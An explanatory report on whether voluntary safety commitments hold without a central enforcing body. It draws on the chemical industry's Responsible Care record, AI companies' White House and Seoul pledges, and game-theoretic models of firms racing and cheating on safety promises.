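# Do voluntary industry safety commitments last when no central body staffs, monitors or enforces them?

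## What counts as a voluntary safety commitment, and what would it mean for one to last?

A voluntary safety commitment is a company's public promise to do something the law does not require, or to refrain from something the law allows. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power operators, banks, clothing brands and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have all made such promises, often after an accident or public alarm. Breaking one is usually legal, so it does not lead to a government inspection or a court fine.

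Some of these promises come with a central body, meaning a separate organisation that supplies staff, monitoring or penalties for the companies' shared commitment. Many come without one, and scholars of industry self-regulation disagree about whether those can work. In industry self-regulation, companies in one industry set rules for their own conduct, usually through a trade association or a joint pledge. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes both sides of the disagreement. Many economists expect self-regulation to fail without explicit penalties, because companies will take credit for a shared standard without making the effort to meet it. Other scholars think embarrassment, shared norms and the exchange of good practice can keep companies in line without formal penalties.

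### Four kinds of commitment

The usual classification of voluntary commitments comes from environmental policy. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* lists unilateral commitments by firms, agreements that firms negotiate with a government, and public programmes that firms may join. *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, from the Italian research institute FEEM, uses the same three types. The unilateral type is too broad for a question about central bodies. In Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, it includes both a safety code for the American chemical industry and McDonald's decision to replace its Styrofoam burger boxes with paper. A trade association has an office, a budget and a membership list, any of which might help hold members to their word, whereas McDonald's acted alone. Separating commitments made through a trade association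 from those a firm makes alone gives four types.

In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise at once to a government, which announces it. In July 2023, for example, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including promises to test their systems before release and to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), contains no penalty for a company that fails to meet them.

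A trade association's code applies to all its members. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, has been a condition of membership in the main American chemical association since 1989.

In a government programme, officials set the target and invite companies to sign up. In 1991, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency invited polluting firms to cut their emissions of seventeen toxic substances by 33 per cent over one year and by 50 per cent over four (Macdonald, Mercier and colleagues, 2006, *Why Do Governments Select Voluntarism as an Environmental Policy Instrument?*).

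A company can also write a policy on its own. In the AI industry, the main form is the safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. One is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the version METR compared, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that reached a "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI set the threshold, an internal group approved the analysis behind it, and the company could rewrite the whole document.

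These kinds of commitment can overlap. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies each undertook to publish a safety framework, so a joint pledge led to a set of company policies. Voluntary commitments can also become legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Those developers can no longer choose whether to have a framework, but they still largely decide how strict it is.

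### What a central body can supply

Staff here means people whose job is to work on the shared commitment rather than on any one company's business. They draft the rules, train the members and follow up with those that fall behind. Monitoring means that someone other than the company checks whether it has kept its commitment. A sanction is a stated penalty for breaking the commitment, such as a fine, expulsion or publication of the breach.

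Two other lists of what makes a scheme effective are close to this one. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King put a direct sanction first and impartial evaluation second, and added a forum where members can discuss and change the rules. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues from political theory that a company is accountable only if outsiders can observe its conduct and a competent body can demand that it justify itself and can impose consequences. Neither list includes staff, but both should, because inspections and hearings take place only when somebody has the job of carrying them out.

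A scheme can have one of these functions and lack another. In the 1990s, Responsible Care had an association whose staff ran workshops and whose stated policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders. But each company assessed its own progress, and, as King and Lenox point out, the code did not require third-party verification. For AI the position is nearly the opposite. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists which of the companies that made the Seoul promise have published a framework and which have not. But METR, a nonprofit, cannot fine or expel any of them, and no company agreed in advance to treat being listed without a framework as a penalty.

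A central body can also rely on a government regulator to impose sanctions. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations assesses plants itself. King and Lenox report that the industry twice chose to pass its assessment to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

The White House pledges of 2023 had neither monitoring nor penalties. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call the lack of monitoring a key design flaw. Six AI companies promised monitoring when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but each is to arrange its own, through an internal team, an independent external auditor and a board committee. The companies are also to meet regularly to set standards. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides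 for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

### Four tests of persistence

"Has the promise lasted?" is really several questions, and the answers can differ. The chapters that follow use four tests.

1. *Text*: the promise still stands, in wording no weaker than at the start.
2. *Membership*: the companies that signed are still signatories.
3. *Practice*: the companies do the work they promised, such as inspections, tests or reports.
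4. *Costly restraint*: a company holds back when the promise demands it and holding back is expensive, as when it delays a product or closes a plant.

Text is the easiest to check, since anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new one. But a change to the text does not always break the promise. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provided for updates, and the companies at Seoul reserved the right to change their approach as long as they explained the change in public. A change counts as failure when it weakens the promise. A pledge that ends because an equivalent law replaces it has served its purpose. Wang and colleagues note that the companies that signed at the White House in 2023 intended their pledges to run until regulations on the same issues came into force.

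When signing takes no money or effort and nobody expels members, a company has little reason to leave and some reason to fear bad press if it does. A full list of signatories is therefore weak evidence on its own that a commitment has lasted.

Practice is much harder to judge, because most of the evidence is inside the companies and many promises are vague. To score companies, Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight White House commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators. They could credit a company only for what it had disclosed, so one that kept its promises but disclosed nothing would have scored zero. Their scores therefore measure disclosed practice, which may understate what companies actually do.

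A commitment to give something up can be tested only when the occasion arises. The companies at Seoul promised that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Until a company has such a model, there is no evidence of whether it would keep that promise, so the absence of a violation should not count as compliance.

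A commitment can keep its wording and its members after some of them stop following it, as an invented case shows. Suppose six companies run warehouses cooled with ammonia, which is toxic if it escapes. They jointly promise to have an outside engineer inspect every safety valve once a year, and to close any warehouse with a failed valve until they have replaced it. Five years later the promise is still on all six websites, unchanged. Nobody has withdrawn, and a seventh company has joined. But in the third year, two of the six stopped paying the engineer and let their warehouse managers fill in the inspection form. In the fifth summer, a manager at another of the companies found a failed valve while the building was full of fruit. Closing would have meant losing the fruit, so the company kept the warehouse running for the nine weeks it took a replacement valve to arrive. No ammonia escaped,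 and nobody outside the company heard about it.

The pledge passes the tests of text and membership, so a journalist who looked at the websites would report that it was healthy and gaining support. It has failed on practice at two companies, and on costly restraint the one time that restraint cost anything. If no valve had ever broken, the test of costly restraint would have no result. A company could also fail on text but pass on practice, by deleting the promise from its website and continuing to pay the engineer.

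### How a commitment goes hollow

The literature on self-regulation has names for what goes wrong in cases like this one.

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without practising it. For example, an eighth warehouse company that never signed and never inspects still gains when the town stops worrying about ammonia.

Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join a scheme because membership hides how they perform. The seventh company might have the oldest valves in the trade and want the pledge's logo for that reason. King and Lenox compare the effect to a smoke screen. A common code makes companies look alike, whereas their separate responses to public pressure would have given outsiders some way to tell them apart.

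Moral hazard occurs when members make less effort after joining, when nobody can see how hard they are trying. The two companies that let the engineer go are an example.

Symbolic adoption, which sociologists call decoupling, means taking on the outward form of a commitment without changing conduct. For example, a company might appoint a director of valve safety but give that person no budget and no authority to close a building. King and Lenox allow that symbolic adoption may come from naivety as easily as from deliberate deception. An executive might change nothing in the warehouse and still believe the appointment settled the matter.

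Monitoring members ought to reduce adverse selection and moral hazard, because both depend on outsiders being unable to see what members do. But it cannot stop a company from free-riding by openly refusing to sign.

### The main AI commitments, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have made their main safety promises at the White House, at an international summit in Seoul, and in their own safety frameworks.

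- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make eight voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI join them. The announcement, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes the commitments as a bridge to government action.
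- September 2023: the first company safety framework appears, by METR's account.
- 21 May 2024: the British and South Korean governments announce the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The first signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They undertake to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. Four more companies join later.
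- 26 July 2024: Apple joins the 2023 commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).
- November 2025: the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts the number of companies that have published or announced a safety framework at twelve or more, over half of them in 2025.
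- December 2025: METR lists twelve companies with published frameworks, namely Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of controls and audits and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, creates no new regulatory requirements.

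## Why would a company keep a promise that nobody enforces?

A company that keeps an unenforced safety promise bears the whole burden itself but shares the benefit with its rivals. The heads of AI companies describe a similar problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) infer from this exchange that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

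### The case for decay

The standard argument for pessimism comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Some goods benefit everyone in a group, including members who did nothing to provide them. An industry's reputation is one of these, so each company does best when it leaves the others to protect it. King and Lenox summarise Olson as arguing that large groups need sanctions to overcome this free-riding. In a small group, one or two members may value the good so much that they contribute more than their share.

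A company has less reason to spend on safety when it shares the benefit with more competitors. As a made-up example, suppose a company can spend $10 million on safer plants, which would protect $100 million of goodwill spread evenly across its industry. In an industry of four companies, it gets back $25 million and has good reason to spend the money. In an industry of 180, roughly the membership of the American chemical association when King and Lenox wrote, it gets back only about $560,000, so it doesn't spend the money, even though the industry as a whole would have gained a net $90 million.

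AI should be an easier case judging only by the number of companies, since seven signed at the White House in 2023 and six in 2026. But Olson's free-rider only saves money, while an AI company that skips a safety test may also reach the market first and take its rivals' customers.

Olson's argument explains why companies stay out of a scheme, but adverse selection and moral hazard can ruin one that companies are keen to join. King and Lenox compare adverse selection to the "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one offer an average price for both, so owners of good cars stop selling. Outsiders give every member of a safety scheme the same credit, which is less than a careful company has earned and more than a careless one has, so careless companies have the stronger reason to join. As they join, the members' average level of care falls, and membership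 becomes worth less to the careful companies. King and Lenox conclude that only informed outsiders can prevent this.

Membership also works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. This protection leaves a company with less to lose from carelessness, and vague rules make it easy to do less. For example, the chemical industry's pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

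### The case for survival

Scholars who think a code can work without formal penalties, many of them sociologists, point first to embarrassment. An association can publish the names of members that fall behind, or show how members compare in a closed meeting of chief executives. According to King and Lenox, the American chemical association considered this its most effective form of pressure and held thousands of meetings and forums a year where leading companies could find and negotiate with the lagging ones.

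A shared code may also change what managers want. The chemical industry's codes extended a company's responsibility beyond its own plants to the whole life of its products, and treated the surrounding community as part of its business. Managers who come to believe this will deal with a leak at a customer's site because they regard it as their problem, even if nobody is checking.

Some good practices also pay for themselves. Each chemical code listed about fifteen steps for organising safety or environmental work, and the association used workshops to share what had worked elsewhere. A company that learns a cheaper way to prevent spills will keep using it without an inspector because it saves money.

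Finally, companies in the same industry share a reputation. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. The whole industry's reputation fell after the Union Carbide disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. Careful companies therefore have a reason to help or press careless ones. A very large company may even benefit from acting alone. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example of a company with so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it would gain from joining regardless of what others did. In the invented example above, a company that owned a fifth of the goodwill would get back $20 million for the $10 million it spent.

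These arguments support different kinds of promises. Learning can explain why companies adopt practices that save money, but not why they would delay a profitable product. Shaming requires someone to identify the laggard and a setting in which its chief executive will feel embarrassed. In the chemical industry the trade association provided both, so this argument relies on a central body, though one without formal penalties. Only a change in what managers want could keep a company to a promise that reduces its profits when nobody is watching, and outsiders would find such a change very hard to verify. The next chapter tests the arguments on both sides against the chemical industry's record.

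### Ostrom's villages and rival companies

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied people who share a pasture, a fishing ground or an irrigation system. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described communities that looked after such resources for generations without a state to police them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, villagers could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more and kept half of the fine.

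The Törbel official was a very small central body, with a job, a rule to check and a penalty to impose. Ostrom showed that people can govern a shared resource without the state, but not that they can do so without monitoring or sanctions.

She identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to meet:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. The people who live under the rules can help change them.
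4. Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences.
6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. The government lets them organise.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, so does the organisation that manages it.

Rival AI companies clearly meet the second and third conditions, since they write their own safety frameworks and helped shape their joint pledges. They do worse on membership, because an AI developer can stay out of a pledge or sign one and not the next, whereas a village knows who its herders are. Amazon and Microsoft signed a pledge at the White House in 2023 but were not among the six signatories of 2026.

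Monitoring is a bigger difficulty. A neighbour can count cows on a hillside, but AI companies often keep their most capable models private before release. Ostrom's fourth condition would require the monitor to answer to the other signatories, but under the 2026 accord each company arranges its own auditor. None of the accord's four layers of controls lets one company bring a complaint against another, and the accord has no penalties. Competition law might restrict companies that wanted to add them. King and Lenox report that antitrust rules often limit how far members of an industry can penalise one another for breaking a collective agreement. Ostrom's eighth condition matters less with so few signatories.

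Ostrom's villagers also expected that they and their children would go on living beside one another, while companies in a race may not expect to coexist in the long run.

### A worked example with two companies

Suppose two companies promise to run the same expensive safety tests. In each round of this game, each company either keeps the promise or cheats. The table gives one company's payoffs, which are invented for illustration.

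| | Rival keeps the promise | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the promise | 3 | 0 |
| Company cheats | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a company does better by cheating whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the promise, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival cheats. If both companies reason this way, they get 1 each when they could have had 3.

Now the game repeats. When one company cheats, the other detects it in that round with probability *q*. After a detection, both cheat in every later round, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. The companies' discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A patient company has a δ close to 1.

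A company that keeps its promise for ever, with a rival that does the same, receives

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Let *C* be the value of cheating in every round. The cheat receives 5 now. With probability *q* its rival catches it, and from the next round it receives 1 a round for ever, worth 1/(1 − δ). With probability 1 − *q* it escapes and is back where it started. So

*C* = 5 + δ[*q*/(1 − δ) + (1 − *q*)*C*],

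and solving for *C* gives

*C* = [5(1 − δ) + δ*q*] / [(1 − δ)(1 − δ + δ*q*)].

Keeping the promise pays when 3/(1 − δ) is at least as large as *C*. Multiplying out gives 3(1 − δ + δ*q*) ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ*q*, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

A company that plans to cheat once and then go back to keeping its word faces the same condition. If detection is certain, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough for the company to keep its promise. If the rival has a one in four chance of noticing, the company needs a discount factor of at least 0.8. With no chance of detection, the promise never holds, because the discount factor would have to be 1, meaning that the company valued the distant future as much as the present.

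Suppose next that the race has a 30 per cent chance of ending after each round. A future payoff now arrives only if the race continues, so a company with a discount factor of 0.95 behaves as if the factor were 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. It keeps its promise only if *q* is about 0.5 or more, compared with about 0.05 when there is no risk of the race ending. If the chance of ending rises above about 47 per cent a round, the company breaks its promise even when detection is certain.

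Monitoring can sustain a promise in this game without fines, but only because the rival responds to what it learns. If the rival were certain to detect cheating but kept its own promise anyway, the cheat would collect 5 a round for ever. An audit report that changes nobody's behaviour would likewise leave cheating profitable. The rival's response is also bad for the public, because the rival punishes the cheat by dropping its own safety tests too.

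A central body with the power to fine could punish a cheat while the honest company kept its tests in place. If the body imposed the fine in the same round as the cheating, and detection were certain, a fine of 2 would be enough to make even a company that cared nothing about the future keep its promise. With a one in four chance of detection, a fine of 8 would be enough.

Promises are harder to sustain in a winner-take-all race than in the game with a 30 per cent chance of ending, because the race ends with a prize for the leader. If cheating improves a company's chance of leading, the payoff from cheating is larger than 5. Once the company has won, its rival also has no later round in which to retaliate.

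The game leaves out several complications. A company whose payoff drops from 3 to 0 would probably suspect cheating, so the game makes sense only if losses appear late or could have other causes. With ten companies, somebody would have to identify the cheat, and abandoning the pledge would punish nine companies for the conduct of one. Even with two companies, if a mistaken accusation occurred in 5 per cent of rounds, the pledge would collapse after twenty rounds on average, though neither company had cheated.

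The companies in this model also don't mind breaking promises. A manager who minded it as much as losing 2 units of payoff would keep a promise even with no chance of being caught. People who argue that norms sustain commitments are in effect claiming that a shared code can make managers mind more.

Even when δ is high enough that the promise can last, both companies cheating from the first round is also a stable outcome, because neither gains by being the only one to keep its word. The companies therefore need some other reason to start keeping the promise.

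### When the cheat shares the danger

The worked game leaves out accidents, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that face a common disaster. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

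The outcome depends on how large the risk is compared with the profit from pulling ahead. At low risk, racing is stable but permanent restraint is not. In a middle range, both racing and permanent restraint are stable. At high risk, firms can sustain restraint, and racing by both is no longer stable. In the middle range, a firm does not gain by slowing down alone if its rival always races. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 times its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 times if it races from the start.

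Fudenberg and Koh also use a grim trigger, in which both firms race forever once either abandons restraint. They then let each firm hide its progress until it deploys a model. In the middle range, restraint now lasts only if cheating is discovered soon enough, because a longer delay lets the cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company, could shorten the delay.

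If the risk of disaster is low, restraint fails however quickly racing is detected. If the risk is high, restraint can last however long detection takes, because a firm that races in secret is exposed to the same disaster. A promise can therefore survive without detection, contrary to the worked game's result, but only when the disaster would ruin the company itself. The risk of pollution or misuse that mainly hurts other people would not restrain a firm in this way unless its managers cared about those people. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms took social losses into account.

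In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. The first firm to stop therefore loses ground until its rival notices. If the delay is typically long enough, one possible outcome is that neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even though both would have stopped if they could have seen each other.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm is unsure whether its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they could either stop at once or race to disaster. Better monitoring can make matters worse at first, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for that news before stopping itself.

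### How much a winner's prize matters

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. In his model, AI labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

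Gan measures how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative risk before a lab will accept the delay. With three labs under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough, but a lab racing the other two requires 8.3 per cent. Of that figure, 0.25 comes from impatience, 0.5 from the kind of free-riding Olson described, since each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The reduction a racing lab requires rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 per cent for two to 10.6 per cent for four.

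Labs race faster when the contest is more decisive. In the model's baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, and labs use half their computing power for research. That share falls to 8 per cent if the contest is half as decisive and rises to 95 per cent, the model's maximum, if it is twice as decisive.

One lab's restraint achieves fairly little. When one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that a rule binding every lab would achieve.

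Gan applies the same model to the White House accord of 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the racing labs would raise the share used for research to 75 per cent, and the risk would still be 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4.1 per cent.

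These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 75 per cent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose a 50 per cent research share. When he starts from a 25 per cent risk instead, the contest accounts for less than half of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which he removes the causes.

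The model is also limited because each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so no lab can watch its rivals and retaliate. It therefore shows that a pledge fails when nobody responds to cheating, but not whether retaliation could save it. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), does include monitoring, but for agreements between two countries, where quick detection limits secret advances.

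The winner's advantage also matters in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that wins the race safely receives a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely receives 1 minus the winner's advantage, so a country gives up little by losing a safe race when that advantage is small.

### Pledges with penalties attached

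Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled safety pledges in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers race for a large prize. Working safely costs more and takes longer, while working unsafely risks losing everything. Before the race, the developers can agree to work safely. If one then breaks the agreement, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty, but nobody punishes a developer that refused to sign.

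In simulations where developers copy the most successful strategies, these pledges reduced unsafe work when safety was best for the group but cutting corners was best for the individual. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, then by the model's formulas this conflict arises when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. At lower risks, the pledge left developers free to take chances openly, which a penalty on all unsafe work would have discouraged.

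When developers could punish each other, the most successful strategy in much of this middle range was to sign, work safely if the other developer also signed, punish a signatory that cheated, and cut corners against anyone who refused to sign. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some developers could still get away with signing and cutting corners.

Developers in this model choose whether to join, but after that much of their compliance depends on penalties, so the result is not evidence that a pledge without penalties would last. The model also makes enforcement easier than it would be in practice, because every violation is noticed and one developer can slow down another. It counts only the developers' own gains and losses, not harm to anyone outside the race, so a 30 per cent risk of disaster can count as acceptable.

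Experimenters have also put people into simplified AI races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in one such race. The unsafe choice earns more in every round, but a company that has chosen it often may lose everything at the end. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links players' choices to what their opponent did, how the first round went and whether they were ahead or behind. If companies behave similarly, the one that has fallen behind is the most likely to break a pledge, even if it signed in good faith. But the researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, and each player in the experiment faced a separate risk, so no disaster could strike both.

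## What happened when the chemical industry ran a safety code without penalties?

Responsible Care has run since 1989. US government records of toxic releases and workplace accidents cover chemical companies whether or not they joined, and economists have used those records to check whether companies that adopted the code behaved better than those that didn't.

### A code of procedures

After the Bhopal disaster in 1984, Union Carbide had another leak, at its pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Between 1980 and 1990, according to industry figures quoted by King and Lenox, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent and unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 per cent. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), wanted to improve that opinion and, according to *Third Party Certification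 and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), also expected stricter regulation. Its members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989.

The six codes together listed more than 100 management practices, covering emergency planning with the surrounding community, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and the care of products after sale. They specified which functions a company should perform and which specialists it should employ, but each company chose its own targets, so it could comply fully by setting a low target and meeting it.

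Members sent the association their self-assessments once a year, signed by the chief executive. In one publication, the association told members to "move at the pace that's right for them", provided they reported continued progress. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. Its staff had recently begun contacting slow members to offer help, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

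The code required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, tested this by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 per cent responded and that 17 per cent of those, or about one in ten of the facilities called, answered all nine questions. In 1996 the association added a voluntary review in which people from other companies checked that a member had the right management systems. When the campaigners repeated their calls in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information the code required.

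### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories above a certain size must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, which gave them three years before the code and seven after it.

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of its "reportable quantity", the size of accidental spill at which federal law requires emergency action. Without weights, a pound of food colouring would have counted as much as a pound of arsenic. The reportable quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11.

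They then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit, for each branch of the industry in each year. A plant's relative emissions are its actual score minus that prediction, so a positive number means it is dirtier than similar plants. A firm's figure is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

The firms that took part in the code in 1990 tended to be large, to specialise in chemicals and to have names or brands that business students recognised. They also tended to operate in dirtier branches of the industry and to pollute more than other firms in the same branch. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join in later years or that clean firms left.

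Members then improved more slowly than comparable non-members. Their relative emissions fell by 0.045 less each year, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.80 across firms. King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself in other years to remove lasting differences between firms. It still estimated slower improvement among members, but the result was no longer statistically significant. This test provided limited evidence because it relied on firms that joined or left, and most members belonged throughout the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the code had slowed members' improvement, and more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

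Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but the improvement sped up mainly among companies that had not signed the code. After 1989, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have directed outside pressure towards non-members, which would mean that Responsible Care did reduce pollution, but at companies that had not signed it.

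The study has several limitations. Members may have reported their releases more carefully than other firms and so looked dirtier than they were. If that made their 1990 figures too high, their slower progress could be partly because further reductions had become harder. The statistical models also explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, since emissions often stay flat for years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment. Toxic releases are also only one of the things the six codes covered.

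### Separating the code from the companies that joined it

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may have differed from non-members from the start. Companies that found pollution hard to reduce might have joined for advice or to deflect criticism. They would have improved slowly with or without the code, making it look less effective than it was. The bias would run the other way if companies that already planned to clean up were more likely to join.

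Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with instrumental variables. An instrument changes a company's chance of joining but can affect a plant's pollution only through membership. If the plant's pollution varies with the instrument, the cause should be the code and not the kind of company that joins.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining the code takes Dow less extra effort, so it becomes more likely to join. When Dow joins, all its plants do, so a plant in Louisiana would become a member for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. Economists can estimate the effect of membership itself by comparing many such plants with plants whose owners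 faced no similar pressure elsewhere.

This method doesn't work for a company with only one plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed and how common membership was in the firm's branch of the industry.

Both sets of instruments depend on assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm. The first fails if what Dow learns in New Jersey also makes the Louisiana plant cheaper to clean up, and the second fails if firms that joined the association before 1989 were already following a different trend from other firms.

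The 2013 study covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to an equivalent non-member plant, and its pollution intensity, which adjusts for the size of the plant's operations, by 15.1 per cent. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the effect of joining the code was equivalent to losing roughly four years of that decline. A member's emissions could still have fallen over the period, but by less than they would have outside the code.

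The size of this effect is uncertain. The earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, found no statistically significant average effect on pollution intensity, with a likely range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The later estimate, a 15.1 per cent increase, is above that range. In the earlier version's unadjusted figures, which appear to favour the code, average pollution intensity fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 per cent at other plants. These figures are a poor guide to what the code did, because members started from a much higher level and differed from non-members in size and type of production.

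None of the main estimates shows that membership reduced pollution on average. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also looked for a group of plants where it had helped. Membership had a more favourable effect at plants that had been dirtier, perhaps because other members pressured or advised them. But the researchers could attribute a significant reduction in pollution to the code at only about 1 per cent of participating plants.

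Their work also casts some doubt on King and Lenox's view that opportunism explains why the code had so many poor performers. They count 126 member firms in 1988, before the code took effect, and King and Lenox count 130 in 1990, so most of the early members had probably joined the trade association before it had a safety code. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were dirtier than those that stayed out, as adverse selection would predict, but so were the firms that left.

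### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more encouraging result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. These plants had 304 accidents that caused at least one death or three hospitalisations. Members' plants had a higher rate of these accidents, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants, but they were also larger and had more hazardous production.

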